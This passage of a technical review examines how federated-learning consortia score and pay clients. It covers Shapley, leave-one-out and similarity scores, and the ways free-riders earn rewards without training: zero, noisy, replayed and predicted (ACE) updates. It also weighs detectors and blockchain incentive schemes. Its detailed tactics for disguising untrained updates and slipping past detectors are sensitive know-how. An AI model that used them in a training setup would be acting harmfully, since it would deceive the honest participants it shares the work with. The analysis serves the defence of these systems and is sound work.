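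Their experiments are better evidence against leave-one-out. When they used the scores to find mislabelled records, leave-one-out did reasonably well with one model but no better than random inspection with two others. Wang and colleagues found that leave-one-out and FedSV were about equally good at finding clients with wrong labels when all clients held similar data, but FedSV did better when the clients' data differed.

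Similarity scores do without v altogether. They compare each client's update with the average of all the updates and reward clients who point the same way. Pejo and colleagues tested one called ADP. It takes the angle between the two updates in each round and averages 1 minus the cosine of that angle over the rounds. If the average is d, the score is

(1 − e^(−1/d)) ÷ (1 + e^(−1/d))

The score approaches 1 for a client that always matches the average. A client whose updates are always at right angles to the average has d = 1 and scores 0.46, and one whose updates always point in the opposite direction has d = 2 and still scores 0.24. The formula has no equivalent of the null player axiom. An update of all zeros has no direction, so the server needs a separate rule for it.

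Cheng and colleagues object that a redundant client can earn a large similarity reward because its update agrees with everyone else's, even if the model would be just as good without it. Liu and colleagues add that clients with unusual data are often the more valuable ones. Pejo and colleagues' results show what each kind of score picks up. They trained an image classifier with five clients who held very different amounts of data, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1:

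| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 18.5% | 51.1% | 14.0% | 6.1% | 10.3% |
| ADP score | 0.170 | 0.556 | 0.128 | 0.054 | 0.091 |
| GTG-Shapley score | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.219 |

ADP closely tracks the amount of data each client has, probably because federated averaging weights updates by record count, so a big client pulls the average towards its own update. GTG-Shapley gives the client with half the data the smallest share, which Pejo and colleagues take as a sign that GTG-Shapley measures quality instead of quantity.

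Their experiment with wrong labels makes that hard to believe. Client 1 had correct labels, clients 2, 3 and 4 had 25%, 50% and 75% of their labels reassigned at random, and all of client 5's labels were random. The GTG-Shapley scores for clients 1 to 5 were 0.203, 0.193, 0.197, 0.218 and 0.189, so client 5 would have collected almost a fifth of the reward.

### A zero update that is not a null player

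*Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* lists "no-free-riders" among the Shapley value's fairness properties, alongside symmetry and additivity. But whether a participant who sends an update of all zeros is a null player depends on how the server combines the updates.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, which starts at 0, and is worth v(w) = 1 − (w − 1)². The starting model is worth 0, and the best possible model, with w = 1, is worth 1. Two clients with the same number of records take part, one honest and one that sends only zeros. If a coalition's model uses the average of its members' updates, the honest client alone moves w by its full update, but the two together move it only half as far.

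| | Honest update 1.5, averaged | Honest update 1.0, averaged | Honest update 1.5, fixed scale of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the zero sender alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worth of the honest client alone | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9375 |
| Worth of both | 0.9375 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| Shapley value of the zero sender | +0.094 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the honest client | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |

In the first column, the honest update alone overshoots, taking w to 1.5. Averaging it with a zero brings w back to 0.75, which is closer to the best value. The zero sender adds 0.1875 when it joins second and nothing when it joins first, so its Shapley value is half of 0.1875. In the second column, the honest update is exactly right and averaging makes the result worse, so the zero sender has a negative Shapley value. Its value is zero when the honest update is 4/3, because the overshoot without averaging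 then does as much damage as the shortfall with it. Leave-one-out doubles both effects, to +0.1875 and −0.25, because it counts only the case in which the zero sender joins last.

The scores in the first column are correct, because the averaged model is better. But the improvement comes from taking a smaller step, which the server could have done at no cost by reducing the step size. The zero sender's payment also depends on the record count it claims, which sets how far the average shrinks. If it claimed half as many records as the honest client, w would be exactly 1 and its payment would rise to 0.125.

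In the third column, the server multiplies each update by a fixed weight, whoever else is in the coalition, and adds the results. A zero update then changes nothing, and its sender gets a value of exactly zero. Cheng and colleagues' game works this way. Liu and colleagues instead divide by the coalition's own record count, as does the procedure in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*. A drawback of fixed weights is that a client on its own moves the model by only a fraction of its update. With ten equal clients, the server would test each client's solo update at a tenth of its strength. Fixed weights also don't help if the server combines updates in some way other than a sum. If it takes the median, for instance, an extra zero can change the result.

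### Aggregation rules, random seeds and validation data

Many servers replace plain averaging with another method to cope with uneven data or resist sabotage. Pejo and colleagues compared federated averaging with four alternatives. FedProx keeps each client's training from straying far from the shared model, and FedNova corrects for clients that do different amounts of local training. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Zeno scores the updates on the server's own data and drops the worst.

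With Krum, ADP could no longer detect bad labels. The client with three quarters of its labels reassigned scored 0.219 and the client with all of them reassigned scored 0.212, the two highest scores, while the client with correct labels scored 0.188. In another test, a client trained on deliberately wrong labels had a GTG-Shapley score of 0.192 with federated averaging and 0.210 with Zeno, the highest of the five. Pejo and colleagues suggest that the robust rules dampened the bad update until it no longer looked harmful.

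They conclude that the aggregation rule substantially distorts the scores, but their statistical tests support this much better for ADP than for GTG-Shapley. Most of the GTG-Shapley shifts are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Some of the statistically significant ADP shifts are also tiny, such as 0.170 against 0.171.

Variation between runs is itself a problem. Across ten repetitions, a typical GTG-Shapley score of about 0.2 had a spread of 0.02 to 0.06, so the same client with the same data could earn a tenth or a quarter more or less by chance.

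*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* covers far more runs (over 20,000, with eight aggregation rules, four image datasets and 70 random seeds) and reports larger discrepancies. In its experiments, changing the rule could move a client's share by up to half of the total reward. Krum performed worst of the eight rules. On one dataset with very uneven splits, the largest gap between a client's share of the reward and its share of the data averaged 51 percentage points under Krum, against about 5 under federated averaging. When the clients held nearly equal amounts of data, paying everyone the same came closer to their shares of the data than any of the eight rules did.

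The two studies probably disagree less than they seem to. Pejo and colleagues test whether the scores from ten runs follow the same distribution under different rules, and for GTG-Shapley they mostly do. The larger study covers the full range of individual differences, including the extremes. These matter more to a consortium than a stable average, because it usually trains its model once and pays once.

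The validation data also affect the payments. If they contain no cases of a rare disease, a hospital that contributes only such cases may look like a null player, even if the others invited it for those cases. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, studied a subtler effect using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar training cases and for which exact Shapley values are easy to calculate. When they added random noise to the validation cases, the training records' values moved towards zero and fewer of them were positive. The noise changed which training records counted as a validation case's nearest neighbours, so it spread the credit around. This happened on synthetic data and on six real datasets.

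Shen and colleagues propose a correction that brings the values close to the originals. But its targets, the original spread and share of positive values, come from the clean validation set, and an evaluator who had that set would not need the correction.

### Who gains when the evaluator chooses v

After fixing the data, the model and the aggregation rule, the evaluator must still choose a scale for performance and decide how to treat coalitions too small to train a sensible model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied choices like these that leave the final model unchanged. Their players were individual records, and they scaled the payments so that the average record earned 1.

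For classification, the evaluator could vary the weight of false alarms relative to missed cases within a narrow range. For regression, it could use the mean squared error or its square root. It could also set a minimum coalition size, up to a tenth of the dataset, and treat any smaller coalition as having an untrained model. On a credit dataset, the choice of minimum size alone could change the median record's payment by about five times the average payment, and some payments by up to 15 times.

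The original game of A, B and C, with Shapley values 0, 1 and 2, shows how this can help a free-rider. If the evaluator decides that one client is too few to train a model, it may set every single client's worth to 0 and leave the other coalitions as they were. A then raises the worth from 0 to 1 when it joins B, and from 0 to 2 when it joins C. A still contributes nothing to the model, but it supplies the second client that the rule requires. The Shapley values become 1/2, 1 and 3/2, so C loses half a million to A. Counting records instead of clients would prevent this only if the server could check the record counts.

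Changing the scale does less damage. If the evaluator takes the square root of every worth, B's share of the total rises from 33 to 38 per cent, at C's expense. A still gets nothing, since worths that are equal with and without A stay equal on any scale.

Someone who wants to favour particular contributors can exploit these choices. Diehl and Wilson give algorithms that search many versions of v for the one that pays a chosen group the most, with little computation beyond calculating the values themselves. Every version would be defensible, so the chosen one would not look like fraud. In a consortium, the member that hosts the server would be best placed to do this. An honest evaluator also cannot justify one version over another to a member who would have earned more under a different one.

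Some of these choices matter less for other semivalues. The Banzhaf value gives little weight to small coalitions when there are many players, so the minimum size hardly affected its rankings, although changes to the performance measure did affect them. Leave-one-out ignores small coalitions completely, and a change of scale never alters its ranking of contributors, but the validation data still affect it as much as they affect any other score.

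Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties agree on v together or follow a standard for their field. They should do so before anyone has seen the scores, and calculate the payments under several reasonable versions of v to see how much they change. Letting every member inspect the validation set would make the scoring easier to check, but it would help anyone trying to tailor an update to the test. In Pejo and colleagues' experiments, attackers needed the whole set to raise their own scores. An outside body could hold the data until training ends and release it when payments are due.

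## Free-riders who send empty, random or replayed updates

Even when the members of a consortium have agreed on v and an honest server scores every coalition, each client decides what to put in its update, and the server receives only the numbers. A client that did no training can send zeros, random numbers or information taken from the other clients' earlier work. The null player axiom is meant for the client that sends zeros. Under the per-round game, a client that reuses the others' work can earn more than one that trained.

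### How to make an update without training

*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) analyses plain and disguised free-riding. A plain free-rider returns the global model unchanged, so the server can catch it by checking whether the difference between the two models is zero.

Random numbers pass that check. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) describes a client that draws every value of its update at random between −R and R, choosing R so that the values are about as large as an honest client's. Fraboni and colleagues describe a disguised free-rider that adds Gaussian noise to the global model. It sets the initial noise level from the size of the first change in the global model, then lowers it each round because honest updates also tend to shrink during training.

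A replayed update, unlike noise, contains information about the task. Every client receives the global model in every round, so it can subtract the previous model from the current one to get the change that the whole group made in the last round. In the toy round with three clients, the group moved the model from 0.50 to 0.54, so a replayer would send +0.04 in the next round. This attack, which Lin and colleagues call delta weights, takes one subtraction per parameter. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* associates noise with clients that have no data or computing power, and replays with clients that have both and withhold them. But a replay needs neither, so a client without data can send one too.

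Two clients that replay in the same round send identical updates, which exposes both. A replay also averages many clients' work, so its values can be less spread out than those of a single honest client's update. Adding a little noise to the replay hides both signs. According to Recasens and colleagues, Zhu and others refined this in 2021 by scaling the replay to follow the trend in update sizes and choosing the noise so that the update's length and angle match those of an honest one. Other free-riders predict or optimise an update to raise its score.

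### Why free-riders still get a good model

A free-rider that wants the finished model has a reason not to spoil it. The one-parameter model from the previous section, where v(w) = 1 − (w − 1)² and the best value of w is 1, shows why null updates do little lasting harm. Suppose an honest client moves w halfway to 1 in each round. If it trains alone, half of the distance remains after every round. If a second client with the same record count sends zeros, the averaged update moves w only a quarter of the way, so three quarters remain. After ten rounds the distance to 1 is 0.001 without the free-rider and 0.056 with it. If free-riders hold nine tenths of the weight, the distance is 0.60. In all three cases w still approaches 1, because the honest client's update is zero only when w = 1.

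Fraboni and colleagues prove a more general version. They assume that federated averaging converges when everyone is honest, and they treat each honest client's loss as a parabola near its best point and the randomness of training as noise. Under these assumptions, the expected difference between the models trained with and without free-riders shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. The result holds whether free-riders send null updates or add noise that averages zero, and it applies to FedProx as well as federated averaging.

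A disguised free-rider does make the final model less predictable. If its noise has variance φ² in every round, it adds

s² × φ² ÷ (1 − (ε + s)²)

to the variance of the final model. Here s is the free-rider's share of all declared records, and ε is larger when honest clients train only briefly in each round. With long local training, ε is close to 0. A free-rider that declares a sixth of the records then adds about 3 per cent of φ², and free-riders that jointly behave like one client with nine tenths of the records add more than four times φ². If the noise fades to zero over the rounds, so does this extra variance.

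Fraboni and colleagues trained five honest clients together with one, five or 45 free-riders. On a task of predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation of honest training even with 45 free-riders. The loss, a finer measure of error, fell so slowly in that case that training did not converge in the planned number of rounds. They explain that honest training already reaches this accuracy in its early rounds, and that further training does not seem to improve the predictions. A consortium that needs every round of training would notice the delay more.

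### What the updates earn in the per-round game

Now suppose that two clients with equal record counts both train honestly in round one. Each moves w from 0 to 0.5, so the model has w = 0.5 and is worth 0.75. In round two, one client trains again and sends +0.25, while the other stops training. The server averages each coalition's updates, and a coalition's worth in this round is the improvement over 0.75. The honest client alone would improve the model by 0.1875.

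| The free-rider sends | Gain from its update alone | Gain from both updates | Free-rider's Shapley value | Honest client's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.109 | −0.039 | 0.148 |
| Noise, +0.1 | 0.090 | 0.144 | 0.023 | 0.121 |
| Noise, −0.1 | −0.110 | 0.069 | −0.114 | 0.183 |
| Replay, +0.5 | 0.250 | 0.234 | 0.148 | 0.086 |
| Replay with noise, +0.6 | 0.240 | 0.244 | 0.148 | 0.096 |
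| Replay with noise, +0.4 | 0.240 | 0.219 | 0.136 | 0.083 |

The free-rider replays the group's last change by sending +0.5 as its own update. On its own, that update takes w to exactly 1 and gains 0.25. Averaged with the honest +0.25, it takes w to 0.875 and gains 0.234. The replayer adds 0.25 if it joins first and 0.047 if it joins second, which averages to 0.148. The honest client adds 0.1875 if it joins first and loses 0.016 if it joins second, which averages to 0.086. The replayer is credited with about 63 per cent of the round's gain.

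As in the previous section, fixed weights (here one half for each update) would make the zero sender a true null player. They don't work against a replay, because the replayer's value is then 0.156, exactly two thirds of the gain.

The noise sender is not a null player, because its update changes the worth of every coalition it joins. Its payment depends on luck, and the two equally likely outcomes in the table average −0.045, slightly worse than sending zeros. But many consortia would find it awkward to charge a member for taking part, and if the server raises negative payments to zero, the noise sender keeps the 0.023 when it is lucky and pays nothing when it is not. The lucky gains are much smaller in a model with millions of parameters, because a random change is almost always nearly perpendicular to the useful direction.

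Under the null player axiom, contributors who send empty updates receive nothing, provided that the server uses fixed weights. The Shapley average keeps expected payments low for most contributors who send random noise, without relying on the axiom. Neither stops payment for replayed updates, because a replay improves the model it is added to, and the free-rider loses almost nothing by adding noise to hide it.

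The fault is in the starting point of the per-round game. Every coalition in round two, including the free-rider alone, starts from a model at 0.5, which already contains what both clients learned from their data in round one. The last change to that model still points in the right direction one round later, so sending it back improves the model. The game credits the improvement to whoever sends the change, because v measures how good a model is, not who found the direction.

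The server does not need a client to supply this information, because it holds the same two global models and could repeat part of the last step itself, a standard technique called momentum. In the example, the replay improves the group's result by 0.047, from 0.1875 to 0.234, but the replayer receives 0.148. The honest client earns less than half of the 0.1875 it would have earned without the free-rider.

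### Replays late in training

In round three the model's parameter w is 0.875, and the group's last change was +0.375. The honest client sends +0.0625, half of the remaining distance to the best value. The free-rider replays +0.375, which on its own takes w past the best value to 1.25 and makes the model worse by 0.047. Averaging the two updates takes w to 1.094, for a gain of 0.007, while the honest client alone would have gained 0.012. The free-rider's Shapley value is −0.026, and the honest client's is 0.033.

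A free-rider that replays a stale step loses money once training has nearly converged, because the remaining distance is much smaller than the distance the group covered in the previous round. But the penalty comes late, and over rounds two and three together the replayer still earns 0.123, more than the honest client's 0.119. If the server raises negative payments to zero, the replayer keeps its full 0.148. It could also avoid the loss by replaying in the early rounds, which carry most of the credit, and sending zeros later.

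The toy example exaggerates the overshoot because the replayer has half the weight and the model covers most of the distance in a few steps. Lin and colleagues point out that the parameters of a real network change very little in each round after the start of training, so they expect a replay to pass most checks for a drop in performance on a validation dataset. A per-round Shapley score uses the same kind of measurement, so a replay that passes the check will also avoid a large penalty.

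### What retraining would change

In the retraining game, each coalition starts from an untrained model, so a replayer on its own has nothing to replay. Suppose a free-rider never trains and the server gives each of two clients a fixed weight of one half. In round one, the honest client sends +0.5, the free-rider can only send zero, and w moves to 0.25. In round two, the honest client sends +0.375 and the free-rider replays the +0.25 change from round one, so w reaches 0.5625 and the model has a value of 0.809.

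In the per-round game, the free-rider receives 0.148 from this run, or 18 per cent of the total. In the retraining game, a free-rider training alone would stay at 0, so its worth alone is 0. The honest client training alone, with its updates still at half strength, would reach 0.4375, for a worth of 0.684. The free-rider adds 0 if it joins first and 0.125 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.0625, or 8 per cent of the total. In the retraining game, the free-rider gets no credit for inherited information but still gets credit for speeding up the group.

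The speed-up comes from the server's small steps and the short run. If the server averaged each coalition's updates, the honest client alone would reach 0.75 in two rounds, and the replayer would slow it down and have a value of −0.064. With fixed weights and enough rounds, training would get close to 1 with or without the replayer, which would add almost nothing. A retraining game therefore gives replays a negative or near-zero value when the honest clients train well without them, and a positive value when the server has set the training up badly.

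This protection requires a lot of computation. Ten clients form 1,023 non-empty coalitions, so the consortium would have to train 1,022 models besides the one it wants. Each honest client would take part in 512 of the runs, while the free-rider would do no work in any. The free-rider could also behave differently in each run, for example by sending zeros in some coalitions and replays in others.

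The members could instead define a coalition's worth by its data and let a trusted party train the models on pooled records. A free-rider with no data would then be a null player, apart from random variation between runs. But federated learning is meant to avoid pooling data, and defining worth this way would give full credit to a client that owns good data but never trains on it.

### Detecting untrained updates by their statistics

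If the payment rule can't exclude replays, the server can try to recognise them before paying. Lin and colleagues tested this with 100 clients training a small network to read handwritten digits. They first used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input and usually reconstructs unusual inputs poorly. When one free-rider sent random values that were too small, the autoencoder reconstructed its update better than anyone else's. DAGMM, a more elaborate detector that also models how typical updates cluster, caught the random values. It missed a replay early in training when the server applied only a small part of each round's average update, because this made the replay small too.

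Adding the spread of each update's values to DAGMM caught a lone free-rider in the settings tested. With 20 free-riders sending replayed updates with added noise, no threshold separated them all from the honest clients. Detection got worse as the share of free-riders grew. This is a problem for any method that looks for outliers, since free-riders stop being unusual when there are many of them.

A client that changes its behaviour is harder to catch. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* starts from an older detector, for which each client submits a table covering one layer of the network. The table records how many local training steps changed each weight by more than the average. The older detector adds these tables up over the rounds, so a client's honest early tables can hide its later free-riding. Even when the tables were not added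 up, the detector failed completely against replays on two of the four datasets when clients held different kinds of data.

In each round of the paper's own detector, S2-WEF, the server computes the group's last change, derives the table that a replayer would have to forge, and looks for clients whose tables resemble that table. It also compares the clients' tables with one another to catch noise. It flags a group of suspicious clients only if at least half of them fail one of the two tests.

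The experiments used ten clients, one of which stopped training after two honest rounds. The detector's mean F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations of dataset, data split and attack. An F1 score is 1 if the detector flags every free-rider and nobody else, and 0 if it catches none. One attack was new and designed to defeat the older detector. It splits the replay into as many small steps as an honest client would take and adds noise to each, which makes the forged table look more natural.

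The lowest score was 0.861, on income data that was unevenly split between clients. In one of the five runs, an honest client's table happened to resemble the simulated replay. S2-WEF removes flagged clients from the average for that round, so an honest client flagged by mistake loses its influence on the model as well as its pay. The method also requires fewer than half of the clients to be free-riders.

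### Testing whether a client trained

Recasens and colleagues argue that statistical detectors lead to an arms race, because a free-rider can always copy one more statistic. Their method, FRIDA, instead looks for traces of training, using techniques from privacy attacks, which infer what data was used to produce a model or an update.

Two of the four tests use membership inference, a method for inferring whether a particular record was in the training data. In every round the server sends the clients 100 labelled records, called canaries, and asks them to train on these after their own data. The loss test checks how well each returned model predicts the canaries, since a free-rider's model should do worse. The cosine test checks whether the direction of a client's update is closer to the directions in which the canaries would push the model than to those for 100 records that the server kept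 back. If it isn't, the server concludes that the client didn't train on the canaries.

The other two tests estimate the mix of labels in a client's data from its update to the last layer of the network. The consistency test measures how much this mix changes from one round to the next. The diversity test checks whether the mix is close to a blend of two others: the whole group's mix, which a replay would produce, and an equal mix of all labels, which noise would produce. Neither test requires extra work from clients.

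The strongest attack was the refined replay of Zhu and others. With eight clients, one free-rider and photos in ten classes, all four tests scored between 0.84 and 0.94 when the data were evenly split. When the split was very uneven, the diversity test scored 0.66 and the other three between 0.20 and 0.34. With 100 classes, the diversity test scored at least 0.98 for every split, probably because a longer list of labels gives it more to compare.

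Against simpler attacks, crude measures such as the length of the update did as well as tests that check for training, or better. On evenly split data with ten classes, length alone scored 0.98 against a noisy replay and 1.00 against noise added to the global model, and none of FRIDA's tests beat that. Checking for training has an advantage when the free-rider has already matched the crude measures, and in large groups with many free-riders. With 100 clients and 40 free-riders, the cosine test scored at least 0.95 because it evaluates each client separately, while the improved DAGMM detector scored 0.05 or less.

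FRIDA can perform poorly when honest clients add noise to their updates to protect their data, a technique called differential privacy. In experiments with this noise, neither canary test scored above 0.25. Recasens and colleagues conclude that the label tests remain effective. Most of their results support this, but the diversity test scored only 0.16 to 0.39 against the noisy replay. All four tests also require access to individual updates, so they don't work with secure aggregation unless the clients add a second server that separates names from updates.

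A free-rider with some computing power can also train on the canaries alone. In the experiments, an honest client had 4,000 records of its own, so training on only the 100 canaries takes a small fraction of the computation. This free-rider passed the cosine test, but the loss test could still distinguish it from honest clients.

The canaries show only that a client did some training. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) considers a free-rider that copies a handful of records until its dataset is as large as the average. This client trains as required and could easily add the canaries, but it contributes little. A score based on the amount of data would not expose it either. The paper computes contribution scores from the updates, without validation data, and flags clients with outlying scores. With one such free-rider among five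 clients, this worked well later in training. In the early rounds, when a replay also benefits a free-rider most, it missed some free-riders and wrongly flagged some honest clients.

### Open training networks

Hospitals and banks at least know who their partners are, whereas anyone can join an open network, and the payments there are real money. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds on Bittensor, an open blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. In their payment system, Gauntlet, a validator applies a participant's update to the current model and measures how much the loss falls on a random sample of data.

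In the per-round game, this is the participant's marginal contribution to the empty coalition, and it has the same fault. In round two of the one-parameter example, the replay would score 0.25 and the honest update 0.1875. Lidin and colleagues describe the problem for a closely related case, in which participants publish their updates to everyone, so a lazy participant can copy another's update before the round closes and get a positive score without computing anything.

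To counter replayed updates, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of data in every round. The validator measures how much an update lowers the loss on the assigned data and on random data. The participant gets +1 for the round if the update helps more on the assigned data, and −1 otherwise. A participant that trained on its portion should usually get +1. The validator keeps a moving average of these marks. A replayed update should help equally on both samples, so its marks should average about zero. Gauntlet multiplies this average by a rating based on the loss scores, so a replayer's total should also be close to zero.

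The last step of the calculation can pay a participant whose total is zero. Before dividing the tokens, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest total from everyone's total and squares the results. Suppose four participants have totals of 2, 2, 0 and −1. The adjusted figures are 9, 9, 1 and 0, so the participant with a total of zero gets a nineteenth of the tokens, about 5 per cent.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet again to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Participants needed at least eight high-end graphics processors. An update that helped more on random data than on assigned data earned a negative score. The network always had slightly more active participants than the number whose updates it used, so that others could replace those who dropped out. The finished model did about as well on standard tests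 as Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained in Meta's own data centres on nearly twice as much text. Free-riders evidently did not ruin the run, but the model's quality does not show how many reward tokens they collected.

Learn Bittensor, an information site about the network, describes two kinds of cheating on its training project. Some participants copy others' updates, while others do good work until they have a high score, then switch off their machines and rely on their reputation. The second kind is possible because Gauntlet uses a rating that builds up over time, as loss scores from a single round are too erratic to base payment on. For the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator could score only five participants per round. Checks that need less computation cover more participants, and each failed check cuts a participant's average mark by a quarter, so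 someone who sends nothing keeps 24 per cent of it after five checks. Someone who replays an update passes these checks because it arrives on time and in the correct format.

That leaves the assigned data as the main defence against replays, and the test is only whether an update does better on one sample than on the other, not by how much. A participant could train briefly on its assigned portion and add the result to a replayed update. The training would earn the +1, and the replay would supply most of the loss score. To test the rating, Lidin and colleagues simulated a participant that trained on twice the usual amount of data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but not this mixture.

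## Updates built to earn a high score

A replayed update repeats the group's last step, so it fails to earn a high score when the next step should be much smaller or go in another direction. A client can avoid this by estimating the next step and sending the estimate as its update. Most scoring methods rate this update highly, even if the client has no data, because it roughly matches the one the whole group is about to make.

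### Why a prediction of the next model scores well

In the one-parameter model from the previous sections, where v(w) = 1 − (w − 1)², suppose honest training now covers four fifths of the remaining distance to 1 in each round. Two honest rounds take w from 0 to 0.80 and then to 0.96, changes of +0.80 and +0.16. In round three, one client trains and the other does not. If the idle client replays +0.16, its update alone overshoots to 1.12, and its Shapley value for the round is −0.0079. But the idle client can also see that the second change was a fifth of the first and predict +0.032 for the third, which is the same update the honest client sends after training on real data.

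The server now holds two identical updates. Either one alone improves the model by 0.0015, and both together improve it by the same amount, because the average of two equal updates is the same update. Each client adds 0.0015 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each gets half. The honest client would have earned the full 0.0015 on its own. The leave-one-out score would give both clients nothing, since removing either one leaves the model unchanged.

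In practice, honest clients' data differ, which helps a client that submits a prediction of the next global model. That model draws on every client's data, so a good estimate of it often does better on validation data than the update of a client with few or unrepresentative records. Similarity scores favor the estimate even more directly, because they compare each update with the group's average, which is what the predicting client is trying to estimate.

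### ACE against five scoring methods

*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack built on this idea. By default, the attacker does no training. It knows which scoring method the server uses and keeps the global models from the last few rounds, but it sees neither the other clients' updates nor the server's validation data. From the stored models, it estimates how the global model's change varies from round to round and extrapolates to predict the next change. When it has too little history or a prediction looks unreliable, it replays an earlier update with a little noise added.

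The experiments used ten clients, 60 rounds and three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and photos in 200 classes (Tiny-ImageNet). Depending on the setup, the clients held equal random shares of the data, very unequal amounts, or data with some classes missing. The attacker was always the client that ranked last when everyone trained honestly. Xu and colleagues chose it because a high-ranking client has little room to rise. Their rank gains, which could be at most nine places, therefore come from the case where the attack can raise a client's rank the most.

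Of the five scoring methods, FedSV is the per-round Shapley value and leave-one-out is the simpler score already described. CFFL rates each client by the validation accuracy of its own model. RFFL uses the cosine similarity between a client's update and the average. GDR uses cosine similarities to estimate Shapley values, but it never tests a coalition's model, so it belongs with the similarity scores. For four of the methods, the table gives the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10, first with honest training and then with ACE, and the number of places the attacker gained.

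| Score | Equal shares | Unequal amounts | Missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV | 0.092 → 0.151 (+9) | −0.024 → 0.137 (+8) | −0.392 → 0.119 (+5) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.051 → 0.231 (+9) | −0.136 → 0.174 (+8) | see below |
| CFFL | 0.099 → 0.105 (+9) | 0.086 → 0.106 (+8) | 0.079 → 0.115 (+8) |
| RFFL | 0.096 → 0.192 (+9) | 0.045 → 0.196 (+9) | 0.096 → 0.189 (+9) |

The paper gives the same figures for leave-one-out with missing classes as for FedSV, probably because of a copying error. When the server selected 70 per cent of the clients in each round, the attacker's leave-one-out share in that split rose from −1.99 to −0.06, and the attacker moved up five places in the ranking.

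**Shapley scores.** When ten clients held equal shares of similar data, each should have got about a tenth of the reward, but under FedSV the attacker got 15 per cent without training. In the split with missing classes, its honest update hurt the model so much that its reward would have been negative. Prediction raised its score by 0.51, to 0.119. An update of all zeros would probably also have raised such a low score, so the final 0.119 is a better measure of what the attacker gained from prediction than the full rise. When the server selected only half of the clients in each round, the attacker still climbed eight, six and five places in the three splits. Xu and colleagues did not test FedSV with more than ten clients because the computation needed for Shapley values grows so fast.

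These results show the attack working on the kind of score that satisfies the null player axiom. Pejo and colleagues describe ACE as an attack on a rudimentary score that uses cosine distance. That description fits ACE's theory, which covers only cosine scores, but not its experiments.

RFFL scores each client by how similar its update is to the average update, and the attacker took almost a fifth of the total score in every split. With 50 clients and equal data shares, its part of the score rose from 0.018 to 0.060, three times the 0.02 that an equal division would give. Part of the weakness is that the average includes the attacker's own update. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a predicted update pulls the average towards it, and that if the server combines updates by a weighted sum, the attacker can always overtake any given honest client by enlarging its update enough. In the experiments,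 enlarging the update helped only a little (0.207 instead of 0.192 with equal data shares), because the attacker already ranked first without it.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues raise two further objections to cosine scores. Two models can point in nearly the same direction and still behave very differently, and an average that may contain bad updates is a poor reference for scoring contributors.

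**Accuracy of a client's own model.** With equal shares under CFFL, the attacker went from last place to first, but its score rose by only about 6 per cent because the ten clients' models were almost equally accurate. The attack would therefore gain the client little if the consortium paid in proportion to the score, but a great deal if only the top few clients got a bonus. On Tiny-ImageNet with missing classes, ACE moved the last-ranked client to second place under CFFL, while a noisy replay, artificially enlarged training data and a scaled-up honest update each gained it nothing.

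### Model quality, cost and countermeasures

Xu and colleagues write that the final model's accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of the best result, but their figures do not quite support this. In the worst case, CFFL on CIFAR-10 with equal shares, the model reached 70.44 per cent under ACE, against 71.84 with honest participation and 73.08 when the client enlarged its training data. With FedSV, ACE either improved accuracy or changed it by less than 0.2 points, and with CFFL on the digits with missing classes it raised accuracy from 79.43 to 83.18 per cent.

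All these comparisons use a baseline run in which the weakest client trains honestly, so they show only that a prediction can do less harm than that client's real data. A fairer test of whether the attacker supplied anything would compare the prediction with leaving the client out.

Prediction can also go badly wrong, because errors build up from round to round. When Xu and colleagues removed the check for unreliable predictions, accuracy under CFFL with unequal amounts of CIFAR-10 data fell from 62.03 to 56.87 per cent, and the attacker stayed in last place. With the check in place, a prediction on CIFAR-10 took 0.004 seconds per round, while honest training took 1.10 seconds, about 270 times as long. Honest training took at least 7.5 times as long as prediction in every setting.

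Xu and colleagues tested six countermeasures, one of which was random guessing. The other five, Multi-Krum, Trimmed-Mean, FABA, Sniper and Foolsgold, try to pick out malicious updates. All five did worse than guessing, even though the server was given the number of attackers. Guessing finds one attacker among ten clients a tenth of the time, for an F1 score of 0.100. None of the other five scored above 0.027, and most of their nonzero scores were 0.017, which is one correct round in sixty.

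Four of the detectors look for updates far from the rest, but a prediction of the average lies close to the middle. Foolsgold looks for clients that resemble each other too closely, and a lone attacker has no reason to resemble another client that closely. Results so far below chance suggest that the predicted update was unusually typical, so a server could in principle reverse the test and suspect the client nearest the middle. But with equal shares of data, that client would often be honest, and an attacker could add noise to move away from the middle. The tests described earlier that look for traces of training are a more natural match for a client that never trains, but Xu and colleagues did not include any.

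### Two manipulations with inside information

Pejo and colleagues gave their attacker much more information. It holds the server's validation data, knows the scoring method and sees the honest clients' updates before the server combines them. They call this a hypothetical worst case and suggest two ways it might arise. One client might host the server in a consortium that can verify the scoring but not the training, or a client might collude with the network provider to eavesdrop. Ordinary encryption should prevent the eavesdropping. The first is easier to imagine, since somebody has to run the server.

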